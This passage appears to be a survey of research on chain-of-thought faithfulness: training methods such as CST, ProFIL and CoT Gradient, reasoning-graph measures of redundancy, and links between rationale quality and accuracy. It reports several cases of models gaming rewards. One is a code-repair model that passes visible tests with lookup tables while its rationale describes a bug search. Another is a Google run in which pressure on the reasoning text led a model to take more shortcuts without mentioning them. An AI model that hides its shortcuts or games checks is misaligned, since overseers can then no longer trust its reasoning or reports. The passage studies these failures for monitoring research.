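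This rationale correctly predicts what the model would do without the user's opinion, but the model may not have first judged the act wrong and then deferred to the user. A model could pass the test by learning which kinds of cue usually change its answers and adding a suitable sentence when one appears. Such a sentence would help someone monitoring the model, but it would be less informative than an accurate account of the model's computation.

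The improvement carried over to six cues that the model had not seen in training. In a separate run with gpt-oss-20b, training on MMLU raised the G-mean by 28–47 points on three other datasets. But these tests still use the same kind of measure. In the closest thing to an independent check, Hase and Potts found that training on cues did not improve predictions for related questions, or vice versa.

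### Cues that argue against an answer

The cues described so far all favoured an option. Hase and Potts also tried four dissuading cues, such as a fake code comment that marks an option as incorrect. These changed Qwen3-235B's answer 18% of the time, nearly as often as the persuading cues (22%). Training raised the G-mean from 34% to 72% for persuading cues, but only from 53% to 57% for dissuading ones.

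Every question had two options, so an argument against one was in effect an argument for the other, and the dissuading cues gave the model no less to disclose. Hase and Potts point out that these cues rely on negation, which language models have often handled badly. The fault could be in the trained model's rationales or in how the simulator read them, and the score alone is not enough to tell which. In their summary, Hase and Potts describe the result as a failure to generalise, but they also write that they ran CST with the dissuading cues. If those cues were in the training data, the model failed to learn the behaviour even from direct examples.

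### Filtering out text written after the answer is settled

Parekh and Goyal (2026), in *Drop the Act*, use a training signal that targets redundancy. Their method, ProFIL, discourages a model from continuing to write after it has settled on an answer. To find that moment, they use a version of Lanham and colleagues' early-answering test. The commitment point c is the first step after which the model gives the correct answer. For a rationale of T steps, with T above 1,

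late share = (T − c) ÷ (T − 1)

A rationale with one step scores 0, and so does one that never leads to the correct answer.

Parekh and Goyal use these labels to train a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal states and estimates how likely each step is to come after the commitment point. During GRPO, which reinforces samples that score above their group's average, the probe reads the states of a frozen copy of the original model as it processes each new rationale. The filter then works as follows:

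r′ = r if the average probe score is below τ, and 0 otherwise

A = (r′ − average r′ in the group) ÷ standard deviation of r′ if the score is below τ, and 0 otherwise

Here r is the ordinary reward for a right answer. The threshold τ was 0.2 for programming and 0.5 for the other tasks. Suppose two of four ticket rationales are right, and the probe flags one of the right ones as repetitive. Ordinary GRPO gives both right ones +1 and both wrong ones −1. With the filter, the concise right one gets a larger boost of +1.73, the wrong ones get −0.58 each, and the flagged one gets 0, so it is not penalised.

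The experiments compared ProFIL with ordinary GRPO on two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. In the table, the flagged share for tool use is the average share of planning blocks flagged, and for the other tasks it is the share of rationales flagged. For the last column, a language model saw one rationale from each method and picked the one with more padding relative to its length.

| Task | Flagged, GRPO | Flagged, ProFIL | Accuracy, GRPO | Accuracy, ProFIL | GRPO judged more padded |
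|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.6% | 0.0% | 77.8% | 83.0% | 71% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 26.7% | 7.6% | 21.4% | 18.3% | 57% |
| Tool use | 52.7% | 46.8% | 52.9% | 55.9% | 72% |
| MMLU-Redux | 1.6% | 0.8% | 62.4% | 62.4% | 58% |

Parekh and Goyal report that the share of flagged rationales fell by 11–100%. The 100% reduction was from three rationales to none out of 500, and the halving on MMLU-Redux was from eight to four. Only the programming result is clearly larger than chance. They also report that programming accuracy rose from 30% to 37%, but those are the best scores reached during training. In the final test, ProFIL solved 24 of 131 problems and GRPO solved 28.

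The flagged share comes from the same probe that filtered the training samples, so the judges' verdicts are better evidence. Another judge, GPT-4.1, had no access to the probe's scores and rated 49 of 100 programming rationales as faithful after GRPO and 73 of 100 after ProFIL. The paired comparisons also favour ProFIL, but its advantage was smallest on programming, where the probe found the largest absolute improvement, and large on GSM8K, where the probe had found almost nothing to remove. The probe and the judges seem to detect partly different things.

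A plain length penalty made the programming rationales shorter than ProFIL's, but the flagged share rose to 37.4%. Each condition had only one training run, so the size of that rise is uncertain.

ProFIL's late share is an imperfect measure of redundancy. The ticket rationale computes 3 × 8 = 24, checks it twice and then subtracts. If the model can't give $26 until the subtraction, the commitment point is the last step and the late share is 0, despite the two useless checks. If the model can do the subtraction internally, the commitment point is the first step, and the written subtraction counts as late even though a reader needs it. A rationale containing only "Ana gets $26" has a late share of 0, the best possible score. A filter based on this measure could therefore encourage a model to leave out its working on easy questions.

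Parekh and Goyal describe a pattern they call a "confidence ritual". On programming problems, rationales with high probe scores were right about 33% of the time and those with low scores about 9%. This correlation follows from the definition, because a rationale can have late steps only if the model reaches the correct answer at some point. Parekh and Goyal state that the measure concerns timing and does not test whether the steps justify the answer or caused it.

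### Limiting what an update can learn from

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, leave the reward alone and change how training updates the model. They want information to pass from the prompt to the rationale and from there to the answer, without a shortcut from prompt to answer. They define three properties:

- Sufficiency: H(answer | rationale) is low, so the rationale leaves little uncertainty about the answer.
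- Completeness: I(prompt; answer | rationale) is close to 0, so the prompt adds little information about the answer once the rationale is known.
- Necessity: changing the rationale changes the answer.

To estimate completeness and necessity, they calculate g, a measure of how strongly a small change to each token would affect the model's loss on the answer:

prompt share = total g over the prompt ÷ total g over all tokens

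rationale share = total g over the rationale ÷ total g over all tokens

A low prompt share and a high rationale share suggest that the answer depends mainly on the rationale. Jia and colleagues checked their measures on two models, which disclosed influential hints 89.4% and 54.3% of the time. The entropy and gradient measures ranked the models in the expected order, but one of the alternatives did not. With only two models, a meaningless measure would have an even chance of ranking them correctly.

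The most consistent of their four training methods is called CoT Gradient. For each linear layer of the network, it uses

Y = (X ⊙ m)W + (X ⊙ (1 − m)) sg(W) + b

X is the layer's input, W its weights and b a constant. The mask m is 1 at the rationale's tokens and 0 elsewhere, and sg(W) means the update treats those weights as fixed. The output Y is unchanged, but only the rationale's positions contribute to weight updates. The update therefore can't directly reinforce copying a hint while writing the answer, though indirect effects are still possible because every position uses the same weights.

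Jia and colleagues tried this on three tasks. In the first, Gemma 3 1B did arithmetic with a professor's guess in the prompt that was right 75% of the time. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to follow the guess, usually without mentioning it. All four methods raised the share of rationales containing the guessed number, but this is a loose measure of disclosure because a model that solves the problem itself will also write that number whenever the guess is correct. For a stronger test, the researchers changed the guess in either the prompt or the rationale. Over the course of ordinary training, the answer became more sensitive to changes in the prompt. With CoT Gradient, it responded to changes in the rationale at least about as much as to changes in the prompt.

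In the code-repair task, Gemma 3 4B earned its reward by passing tests it could see, and it learned to cheat by submitting lookup tables of the expected outputs. The visible pass rate approached 100%, while the rate on hidden tests levelled off at about 32%. After ordinary training, the rationales almost never showed the lookup table and instead described a search for the bug. CoT Gradient and two of the other methods made the table appear in the rationale much more often, but did not stop the cheating.

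The best evidence comes from training Qwen2.5 7B on mathematics problems without hints, then testing it on 1,000 problems with wrong hints added. Models trained with and without CoT Gradient followed the hints about equally often. With ordinary training, the share of hint-following answers whose rationale reflected the hint fell as training went on. With CoT Gradient, that share levelled off at about 90% on the looser of two measures, and explicit acknowledgement remained stable. The test therefore measured disclosure, which neither training run had rewarded.

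Such a test is needed because a rationale can meet the three formal conditions without disclosing what influenced it. Suppose a hint leads the model to write "the answer is $24" without mentioning the hint, and the model then copies $24 as its answer. This rationale meets all three conditions because it determines the answer, the prompt adds nothing further, and changing the rationale would change the answer.

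### Rewarding each supported sentence

FaithRL, Nie and colleagues' method for questions about a passage, rewards groundedness sentence by sentence. If the final answer is wrong, the whole rationale gets −1. If it is right, a supported sentence gets

reward = 1 − 0.2 × L − repetition penalty

L counts how often the rationale has returned to the same earlier sentence, using a similarity threshold of 0.9. Before the repetition penalty is applied, the reward can't fall below 0, and two repeated checks of 3 × 8 = 24 would still receive 0.8 and 0.6. The formula reduces the reward for repetition, but it takes five returns to the same sentence to remove it entirely.

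Nie and colleagues also tested training without these rewards. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the passage supported 67.4% of answers on one news dataset, but it supported every sentence in only 6% of rationales. As GRPO trained the model on answers alone, support for its answers rose and the share of fully supported rationales fell. They attribute this to GRPO reinforcing unsupported sentences whenever the answer is right.

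Averaged over five datasets, GRPO raised the share of supported answers in this model but lowered it from 81.3% to 80.0% in Qwen3-0.6B and from 90.1% to 81.8% in Qwen3-1.7B. The fall in supported rationales may partly reflect their length. If each sentence has a 95% chance of being supported, independently of the others, 60% of ten-sentence rationales will have no unsupported sentences, compared with 36% of twenty-sentence ones. The share of unsupported sentences during GRPO would be a fairer measure.

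FaithRL's main tests measure the same property that it rewards, though with a different model as judge. A somewhat more independent test uses new questions about facts that the untrained model had misread. On these questions, the passage supported 65.5% of the small model's answers after FaithRL, compared with 52.9% after GRPO and 40.5% before training. The model had apparently learned to read the passage more accurately. None of these tests measures whether the sentences the model writes produce its answers.

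### Training that made a model quieter about its shortcuts

Training on the text can also make a rationale less informative. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes an example from the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in which Google analysed a small training run, separate from any production model, that put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning. Google looked at shortcuts, or ways of earning the reward without doing the task as intended, like the lookup tables in the code-repair experiment.

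During training, terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

The number of openly discussed shortcuts fell by much less than 61%. Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start, 11 silent and 89 open. If the total rose by 26%, there were 126 at the end, about 46 silent and 80 open. Silent shortcuts roughly quadrupled, while open ones fell by only about 10%. The model may have used fewer telltale words even when it discussed a shortcut. Anyone who judged this run by counting such words would have seen a large improvement while the behaviour was getting worse.

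In a comparable run after Google had hidden the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This supports the view that the pressure on the text caused the decline, although two small runs can't show how large the effect would be elsewhere.

### When training on the text should be safe

In *Aligned, orthogonal or in conflict*, a paper from March 2026, Kaufmann and colleagues ask when developers can safely optimise a rationale. The three terms provide a simple test when applied to the relation between a reward for the text and a reward for the answer:

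- Aligned: text that earns more reward also helps the model to reach rewarded answers.
- Orthogonal: the model can satisfy the text reward without gaining or losing anything on its answers, as with a rule that steps must have numbers.
- In conflict: a behaviour earns reward through the answer but loses reward if the text reveals it. The model can collect both rewards by continuing the behaviour and leaving it out.

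In Google's run, the model took more shortcuts and mentioned a smaller share of them. This fits the description of a conflict if shortcuts still earned reward and the pressure on the text penalised mentioning them.

CST reverses the incentive by rewarding the model for admitting a cue's influence without penalising it for following the cue, and the model accordingly disclosed more. But this is only a partial test of the account, because Hase and Potts did not combine CST with a reward for correct answers. A conflict could appear if a developer also penalised rationales that admit to deferring to the user. The sentence about the doughnut would then be penalised, and the model could avoid the penalty by deferring without saying so.

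ProFIL comes close to the orthogonal case as long as the text it removes has no effect on the answer. The model trained with it solved four fewer programming problems, perhaps by chance or perhaps because some of the late checking was useful. A model could also evade the filter by writing padding that the probe misses. Parekh and Goyal report that after training, the probe still perfectly separated late from necessary text in programming rationales, which is evidence against such evasion for the length of training they tried.

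FaithRL looks aligned, because supported sentences should help a model answer questions about a passage. But models trained with rewards of this kind learned to write true sentences that added nothing, so Nie and colleagues needed penalties for repetition. The rationales became more redundant but did not hide a behaviour, and a test for conflict would not have predicted this failure. Graph-aware fine-tuning, which trains on the links between steps, targets this kind of fault more directly.

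The information-flow experiments fall outside the three categories because they involve no reward for the text. They show that disclosure can fall even without a conflict. When Jia and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B with ordinary reinforcement learning, it became less likely to disclose the hints it followed, although nothing penalised it for mentioning them.

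## Measuring step links and redundancy with a reasoning graph

Detecting true sentences that add nothing to a rationale requires recording which earlier steps each step builds on. It also helps to test whether the model used those steps, because a link visible in the text may not have affected what the model wrote next. Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026) measure both the links in the text and their effect on the model in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*. CoTJudger, the graph-based measure of redundancy from Li and colleagues, is based only on the text.

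### Building the graph

Liu and colleagues had models write numbered steps, each with a subgoal, some reasoning and a result, followed by a final answer. An annotator model, DeepSeek V4 Pro in most experiments, then listed the support of each step and of the final answer. A support is a set of earlier steps whose results, together with the question, are just enough to derive the step or answer, so removing any member would make the derivation fail. Each member of a support set gives one step link.

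An off-path step is one from which no chain of step links leads to the answer. Suppose the ticket rationale contains an idle calculation:

1. 3 × 8 = 24, so the tickets cost $24.
2. 6 × 8 = 48, so $50 would buy at most six tickets.
3. 50 − 24 = 26, so Ana gets $26.

Steps 1 and 2 follow from the question alone, so neither has any support. Step 3 depends on step 1, and the final answer depends on step 3, so these three form a chain and step 2 is unconnected. Step 2 is true, but it is off-path because neither step 3 nor the answer uses the 48.

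### Dependence inside and outside the support

To find out what the model's predictions depend on, Liu and colleagues compute the probabilities of each token in a step three times. The model sees the question with all earlier steps, then with only the support, then with no earlier steps. It always sees the part of the current step that comes before the token. They compare the results using the KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ:

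D1 = Σ KL( P(token | question, all earlier steps) ‖ P(token | question, support) )

D2 = Σ KL( P(token | question, support) ‖ P(token | question) )

The sums run over the tokens of the step. D1 is dependence beyond the support, or how much the other earlier steps change the prediction once the support is known. D2 is the dependence that the support explains. Adding up both quantities over all the steps and the final answer gives two scores:

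unfaithfulness = D1 ÷ (D1 + D2)

inefficiency = (D1 + D2 in off-path steps) ÷ (D1 + D2 in the whole rationale and answer)

With invented values for the ticket rationale:

| Step | Support | D1 | D2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The tickets cost $24 | None | 0 | 0 |
| 2. $50 would buy six tickets | None | 3 | 0 |
| 3. Ana gets $26 | Step 1 | 1 | 11 |
| Final answer: $26 | Step 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Total | | 5 | 15 |

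Unfaithfulness is 5 ÷ 20 = 25%, and inefficiency is 3 ÷ 20 = 15%. The unfaithfulness formula also works for a single step or for the final answer. For the final answer, it gives 1 ÷ 5 = 20%, which Liu and colleagues call answer-level unfaithfulness.

Even a long off-path step therefore adds little to the inefficiency score if the model would have written much the same text without the earlier steps. A step's position also affects the score. If the calculation about six tickets had come first in the rationale, it would have added nothing, because it would have had no earlier steps to depend on.

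Because both scores depend on the order of steps, Liu and colleagues tested whether models naturally write steps in a favourable order. They rearranged the steps of each rationale without breaking any links, then ranked the original order among the alternatives from 0 (best score) to 1 (worst). For Qwen3-30B, the average ranks on both scores were between 0.36 and 0.52 across three datasets, so the model showed at most a mild preference for faithful or efficient orders.

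The scores are also approximate. In theory, hiding a step means averaging over everything it could have contained, but Liu and colleagues cut it from the text instead. Solutions with missing steps are unusual, so the gap itself may cause some of the change in the model's predictions.

### Hidden hints

Liu and colleagues checked that the unfaithfulness score detects hidden dependence by running Qwen3-30B twice on each question. The second prompt contained private information that the model could use but must not mention. This information was either an expert's confirmation of the answer from the first run or an outline of the subgoals from the model's first solution. The questions came from MATH, the harder mathematics set Omni-MATH-2, and 2WikiMultiHopQA, which requires combining facts from several Wikipedia passages.

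| Dataset | Unfaithfulness measured on | Original prompt (%) | Confirmed answer (%) | Outline (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Final answer | 3.14 | 5.01 | 3.40 |
| MATH | Whole rationale | 17.65 | 17.24 | 18.92 |
| Omni-MATH-2 | Final answer | 2.93 | 6.21 | 4.04 |
| Omni-MATH-2 | Whole rationale | 19.69 | 19.61 | 20.51 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | Final answer | 5.45 | 7.73 | 6.08 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | Whole rationale | 25.97 | 24.22 | 32.84 |

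As the researchers had predicted, confirming the answer mainly raised the answer-level score, and the outline raised the score for the whole rationale. The effect of confirming the answer persisted on MATH when they used a different annotator, GPT-6.1 Terra (2.82% to 4.84%), and when the model wrote without the step template (9.18% to 18.47%). The evidence for the outline's effect is weaker, because with GPT-6.1 Terra the score for the whole rationale on MATH rose only from 19.67% to 19.84%, well within the standard error of about 0.4.

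A third version told the model that its first answer was wrong, and the researchers kept the cases where it then changed its answer. Both scores rose, but on MATH the changes for Qwen3-30B were smaller than the standard errors. The effect was much clearer for Ministral-3-8B on 2WikiMultiHopQA, where answer-level unfaithfulness rose from 14.84% to 32.56%.

The answer-level score can rise without an increase in D1. According to the formulas, the whole prompt, including the hint, stays visible in all three contexts, so copying the answer from the hint adds nothing directly to D1 or D2. But the hint makes the written steps less necessary for predicting the answer, which lowers D2. If D1 stays at 0.1 while D2 falls from 3.1 to 1.9, the score rises from about 3% to 5%, even though the answer's dependence on unsupported steps hasn't changed.

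One of the worked examples fits this explanation. In a question about the area of a circle, D1 for the final answer was about 0.000001 and D2 was 4.17, so answer-level unfaithfulness was nearly zero. When the prompt confirmed the answer, the score rose to 12.5%. If D2 had stayed the same, D1 would have had to increase about 500,000-fold to produce that score. D2 more likely fell sharply, but Liu and colleagues report only the ratio for answers with hints. The score could still serve as a warning that the answer has stopped depending on the written steps, although the name "unfaithfulness" suggests something more specific.

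### Requests for less or more redundancy

Liu and colleagues also asked Qwen3-30B to avoid digressions, repeated calculations and unnecessary alternative derivations. On MATH, inefficiency fell from 35.60% to 17.65%, and the average number of tokens in off-path steps fell from 140 to 63. When they instead asked the model to elaborate on its off-path steps, inefficiency rose to 48.52% and the average number of off-path tokens rose to 375.

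The way the researchers selected questions exaggerates both changes. They compared only questions whose original rationale already had off-path steps, because the request to elaborate can't be applied without them. Across all the original MATH rationales, average inefficiency was 8.38%. A second attempt at the selected questions would probably have fewer off-path steps even after a neutral change to the prompt. For the request to elaborate, the researchers kept only responses with more off-path tokens than before, which guarantees the rise in tokens. With GPT-6.1 Terra as annotator, the request for efficiency reduced inefficiency less, from 24.66% to 17.73%. The evidence for the direction of the effect is convincing, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

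In one example, the model had to find f(0), given that f(x) + f(2x) + f(2 − x) + f(x + 1) = x for every x. Setting x to 0 and then to 1 gives two equations that together yield f(0) = −1/4. The model also tried x = 2 and x = −1 but never used the results, and these two steps accounted for the whole inefficiency score of 32.3%. When asked to be efficient, it still tried both values but in fewer words, and the score fell to 29.1%.

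The original solution to this problem also contained a failed attempt with x = 1/2. That attempt didn't count towards inefficiency because the model had written it inside the step that found f(0), and links between whole steps can't reveal redundancy within a step.

### Training on the model's own solutions

Liu and colleagues then tried to improve the scores with rejection sampling fine-tuning, which, like the accuracy filter compared with MARIO, trains a model on its own correct solutions. They tested an ordinary version and two that use the graph.

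The efficiency version deletes off-path steps from the solutions before training. In the ticket example, it would delete the calculation about six tickets and keep the rest. The faithfulness version keeps every step but changes the training objective to

(1 − α) × log P(solution, with all earlier steps visible) + α × log P(solution, with only the support visible)

The second term rewards the model for predicting each step from its support alone. Liu and colleagues prove that for small α, training with this term is roughly the same as ordinary training with a penalty of α × D1. It avoids computing D1, which would require comparing probabilities over the entire vocabulary at every token.

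These are the results for Qwen3-4B on MATH:

| Training | Unfaithfulness (%) | Inefficiency (%) | Tokens in off-path steps | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.26 | 13.34 | 59 | 75.7 |
| Ordinary | 19.77 | 16.83 | 67 | 78.2 |
| Faithfulness version | 19.66 | – | – | 78.5 |
| Efficiency version | – | 10.00 | 46 | 78.2 |
| Both combined | 18.25 | 11.83 | 50 | 78.8 |

Ordinary training made the model more accurate but worsened both scores. Inefficiency seems to rise generally, since it rose in all five combinations of model and dataset that the researchers trained. Filtering only by answer doesn't select against off-path steps, but that doesn't explain why they became more common. The rise in unfaithfulness was specific to Qwen3-4B on MATH. In three other settings the score barely changed, and for Ministral-3-3B it fell from 27.37% to 22.00%.

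Deleting off-path steps reduced inefficiency to below its level before training, with no loss of accuracy compared with ordinary training. In Qwen3-30B, it also reduced inefficiency to 4.53%, compared with 9.05% after ordinary training. Liu and colleagues prove that average inefficiency can't exceed the KL divergence between the shortened solutions and the model's own output. Since inefficiency can't exceed 1 anyway, this bound is only informative when the divergence is below 1, so the experiments are better evidence.

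The faithfulness objective had very little effect. On MATH, it improved on ordinary training by 0.11 points, with a standard error of about 0.6 on each score. The unfaithfulness score was slightly lower than after ordinary training in all five settings, which would happen only about 3% of the time if the objective had no effect, so the objective may help slightly. But a larger α did not produce a larger improvement. The researchers tried nine combinations of α and learning rate with Qwen3-4B, and the objective beat ordinary training in six. At the highest learning rate, unfaithfulness rose as α increased.

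The combined version lowered unfaithfulness by 1.5 points compared with ordinary training. Much of this drop may come from deleting off-path steps, because all the dependence in a step with no support counts towards D1. But deletion alone left unfaithfulness almost unchanged in Qwen3-30B (19.38%, compared with 19.35% after ordinary training). Reporting unfaithfulness for the efficiency version of Qwen3-4B would help show how much of the drop comes from deletion.

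### Accuracy without the off-path steps

Liu and colleagues also removed the off-path steps from finished rationales and had the models answer again. Accuracy changed by at most 0.5 points in eight of ten combinations of model and dataset. Both exceptions were on 2WikiMultiHopQA, where accuracy fell by 3.34 points for Qwen3-4B and 1.34 points for Ministral-3-8B.

This is good evidence that the models did not need these steps to state an answer once the rest of the solution was written. But the test, like He and colleagues' edits to finished rationales, can't show whether the steps helped earlier. For example, trying x = 2 may have helped the model notice that its first two equations were enough.

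Pruning lowers accuracy more in long rationales. *Graph-Based Chain-of-Thought Pruning for Reducing Redundant Reflections in Reasoning LLMs* (Yuan, He and colleagues, 2026) used an annotator model to label each step as progress or review, where review steps check or restate earlier material. It then deleted review steps that either led to fewer than two later steps or fell in roughly the last tenth of the graph. This cut the average rationale from 6,468 tokens to 4,439. A 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 then answered 93.70% of questions correctly from the pruned rationales, compared with 98.95% from the full ones. Evidently, either some of the deleted checks mattered or the deletions made the text harder to follow.

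Li and colleagues suggest that repetition in the middle of a long rationale helps the model keep track of the context. In their test, GPT-5 rewrote the shortest effective path with the final answer hidden, and models given this version kept their accuracy about 95% of the time.

A model can adapt to shorter rationales through training. Yuan and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on pruned rationales, then used preference training to favour correct rationales with less review, and then used GRPO with a length penalty. Average length fell from 8,134 to 4,660 tokens, and accuracy rose from 59.72% to 60.95%. The length penalty probably caused part of the shortening. The model also used words such as "wait" and "hmm" less often and "therefore" much more often.

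### Wrong answers and uncertain answers

Liu and colleagues' unfaithfulness and inefficiency scores don't reliably distinguish right answers from wrong ones. They measured this with Cliff's δ, the chance that a random wrong answer scores higher than a random right one minus the chance that it scores lower, so 0 means no tendency either way. For Qwen3-30B, δ for answer-level unfaithfulness was −0.12 on both mathematics datasets and 0.25 on 2WikiMultiHopQA. For unfaithfulness over the whole rationale, δ was positive on the mathematics datasets and negative on 2WikiMultiHopQA. For inefficiency, δ was at most 0.08. These results concern each score alone, and other researchers have trained classifiers to predict correctness from many graph features.

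The step template may have weakened the link between wrong answers and inefficient rationales. When Qwen3-30B solved MATH problems without the template, δ for this link rose to 0.31. The template asked for three to ten steps where possible, which may have limited how inefficient a wrong solution could become.

Answer-level unfaithfulness was more closely related to uncertainty. In every model and dataset tested, it tended to be higher when the model's probabilities for the answer tokens were more spread out. The rank correlation (Spearman's ρ) ranged from 0.330 to 0.796, where 1 means identical rankings. For D1 alone, it ranged from 0.483 to 0.883.

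Part of this relationship may be almost automatic. If the last step says that Ana gets $26, the model can copy the answer with near certainty even without the other steps, so its uncertainty and D1 are both close to zero. When its uncertainty is higher, other steps have more room to shift its prediction. The correlation therefore does not show that hidden dependence causes uncertainty. It also weakened quickly for earlier steps. For Qwen3-4B on MATH, it fell from 0.585 for the final answer to 0.242 for steps one link away and 0.044 for steps two links away.

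### How much depends on the annotator

Both scores depend on the annotator's support sets. Liu and colleagues had three models annotate the same MATH solutions from Qwen3-30B, and the links largely agreed, with pairwise agreement averaging 0.92 to 0.95 (1 means identical graphs). Across annotators, inefficiency ranged from 7.74% to 8.46% and unfaithfulness from 19.16% to 20.86%. The spread in unfaithfulness is larger than the effect of the outline on MATH, so scores from different annotators should not be compared directly.

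Agreement between models also doesn't guarantee that they are right, since they may make the same mistakes. Yuan and colleagues had people check 100 steps in their graphs, but only for the type of step and whether it contained a single idea. *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs* (Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence on the links. It defines the premises of a step in nearly the same way. Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues used OpenAI's o1-preview to label the premises and checked 71 of its labels by hand. Four were wrong, usually because the model had listed an extra step. An older model, GPT-4o, found 89.8% of the labelled premises on MATH, but only 69.4% of the steps it listed were among those premises.

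An unnecessary premise does little harm when the goal is to verify each step from its premises, as it was for Mukherjee and colleagues. It matters more for Liu and colleagues' scores because it moves dependence from D1 to D2 and can connect an off-path step to the answer. For example, if the annotator wrongly listed the calculation about six tickets as support for the subtraction, the inefficiency of the ticket rationale would fall from 15% to 0.

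Some cases have no single right annotation. Suppose step 2 of the ticket rationale were "Checking: 3 × 8 = 24". The subtraction uses the 24 only once, so the annotator can link it to either the original calculation or the check. If the annotator picks the original calculation, the check is off-path and adds to inefficiency. If it picks the check, the original calculation may become off-path, but inefficiency is 0 because the original calculation is the first step and has no earlier step to depend on.

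The requirement to leave out unnecessary steps also needs a limit on how much reasoning one derivation can contain. Anyone who can do the arithmetic can derive $26 from the ticket question alone, so on a strict reading the subtraction needs no support. Liu and colleagues therefore define support in terms of what is "locally derivable" and tell the annotator to include an earlier step if the new one uses its result. The annotator has to decide what counts as local, which is especially difficult on 2WikiMultiHopQA because the passages already contain the facts that a step reports. If the annotator sometimes missed a useful step for this reason, that could explain why deleting off-path steps lowered accuracy there.

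### When dependence outside the support is reasonable

Even with perfect annotation, D1 would include harmless dependence. After setting x to 0, a model has good reason to try x = 1 instead of trying 0 again. That choice depends on the earlier step, but the resulting equation follows from the question alone, so its support is empty and all its dependence counts as unfaithful. D1 also includes the effects of wording. Liu and colleagues exclude fixed labels such as "Result:", but a model that has written "$24" in one step is more likely to use a dollar sign in the next.

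A low score does not guarantee faithfulness either. A rationale consisting only of "Ana gets $26", followed by the answer $26, scores 0 on both measures because its single step has no step before it and fully supports the answer. A user's wrong suggestion can also shape the whole rationale without raising the scores, because they take the prompt as given.

Editing the off-path step could help distinguish harmless dependence on its wording from more important dependence on its calculation. In the ticket rationale, a researcher could change the 48 to another number and, separately, reword the sentence while keeping the number. If only the rewording affected the subtraction that follows, the model would be picking up the step's style. If the new number changed the result, the model would be using a calculation that the written argument does not rely on.

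## Whether a rationale's quality predicts the answer's accuracy

Liu, Zhang and Lei found only a weak association between their graph scores and right answers, but another measure of quality might do better. "Better rationales go with better answers" can also mean three separate things:

- Association: right answers come with better rationales on average.
- Prediction: someone who has the rationale, but not the correct answer, can judge whether the model is right more reliably than by always guessing the more common outcome.
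- Causation: improving the rationale would make the answer more likely to be right.

If a model links its steps clearly on easy questions and poorly on hard ones, clear links would accompany right answers, and a classifier could use them to predict accuracy. But rewriting a muddled rationale more clearly might not correct the answer, because the difficulty of the question caused both the poor links and the wrong answer.

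### Right answers with wrong steps

In an example from *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, a model solves a wrong equation to get x = −827, then gives the right answer, x = 73, in the next step. *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* distinguishes errors inside a step, like this wrong equation, from faults in how valid steps fit together, such as missing or redundant steps.

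Two studies measured how often right answers have flawed rationales. In *PRO-Step* (2026), which covers questions answered from retrieved documents, 19.8% of the rationales chosen for preference training by their answers alone had a flawed intermediate step. Choosing them with a model that scores each step reduced this to 10.7%. *EngTrace* (2025) tested five models on engineering problems and reports arithmetic slips in the rationales for 0.6% to 14.3% of right answers, depending on the model. The rate depends partly on how much arithmetic a model shows.

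These figures are compatible with a strong association between rationale quality and accuracy. Suppose 90 of 100 answers are right, and flawed rationales accompany nine of the right answers (10%) and nine of the ten wrong ones. Half of the 18 flawed rationales then lead to a right answer, which is about the share that GRACE reported, compared with 81 of the 82 sound rationales.

A sound rationale can also come with a wrong answer. In *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026), adversarial messages made Qwen3-32B abandon right answers to multiple-choice questions. On one dataset, with the model's reasoning mode on, the rationale still reached the right option in 50.7% of these cases.

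Averages can make the association between rationale quality and accuracy look stronger than it is for single answers. *TRACE* (2026) scores how well a rationale is constructed as an argument. Across 273 combinations of model and benchmark, the average score correlated with accuracy at 0.741. The correlation was above 0.78 within each of the seven models, so differences between models do not explain it, but differences between benchmarks could. If easy benchmarks produce both well-constructed arguments and right answers, the averages will correlate even if the score is useless for distinguishing right answers from wrong ones on any one benchmark.

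### Predicting correctness from structure

Banfi, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought*, tested prediction for individual answers. Their method, CoT2Graph, gives a classifier the links between steps but not the text. They applied it to two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and to MiMo-7B-RL, which Xiaomi trained with reinforcement learning:

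1. Generate a rationale for each of 545 GPQA questions, and split it into steps at words such as "therefore" and "wait".
2. Have Llama 3.1 8B read each pair of steps and label the link as inference, background, observation, planning or checking, repetition, or none, with a strength from 0 to 10.
3. Merge steps that repeat each other.
4. Give a graph neural network each step's position and number of links, along with the type and strength of each link.

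The network represents each step as a list of numbers, h. It updates them twice using the steps that link to it:

new h for step i = σ( Σ aⱼᵢ × W × hⱼ )

The sum covers step i and every step j with a link to it. W is a learned matrix, and σ is a simple non-linear function. The weights aⱼᵢ add up to 1, and each depends on the two steps and their link. The network then averages all the steps and estimates the probability that the answer is right.

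The text still has an indirect influence because Llama read it to label the links. If Llama gives a low strength to a step that does not follow, the graph contains some information about the argument's quality.

Banfi and colleagues compared CoT2Graph with logistic regression on the rationale's length alone, and with LCoT2Tree, an earlier method that represents a rationale as a tree. The last two columns help to interpret the accuracy figures:

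| Model that wrote the rationales | Length only (%) | LCoT2Tree (%) | CoT2Graph (%) | CoT2Graph macro F1 (%) | Minimum share of the more common outcome (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek distilled, 7B | 65.9 | 68.2 | 70.5 | 62.0 | about 59 |
| DeepSeek distilled, 14B | 57.6 | 62.9 | 65.4 | 58.2 | about 53 |
| MiMo-7B-RL | 61.4 | 63.0 | 64.8 | 51.5 | about 59 |

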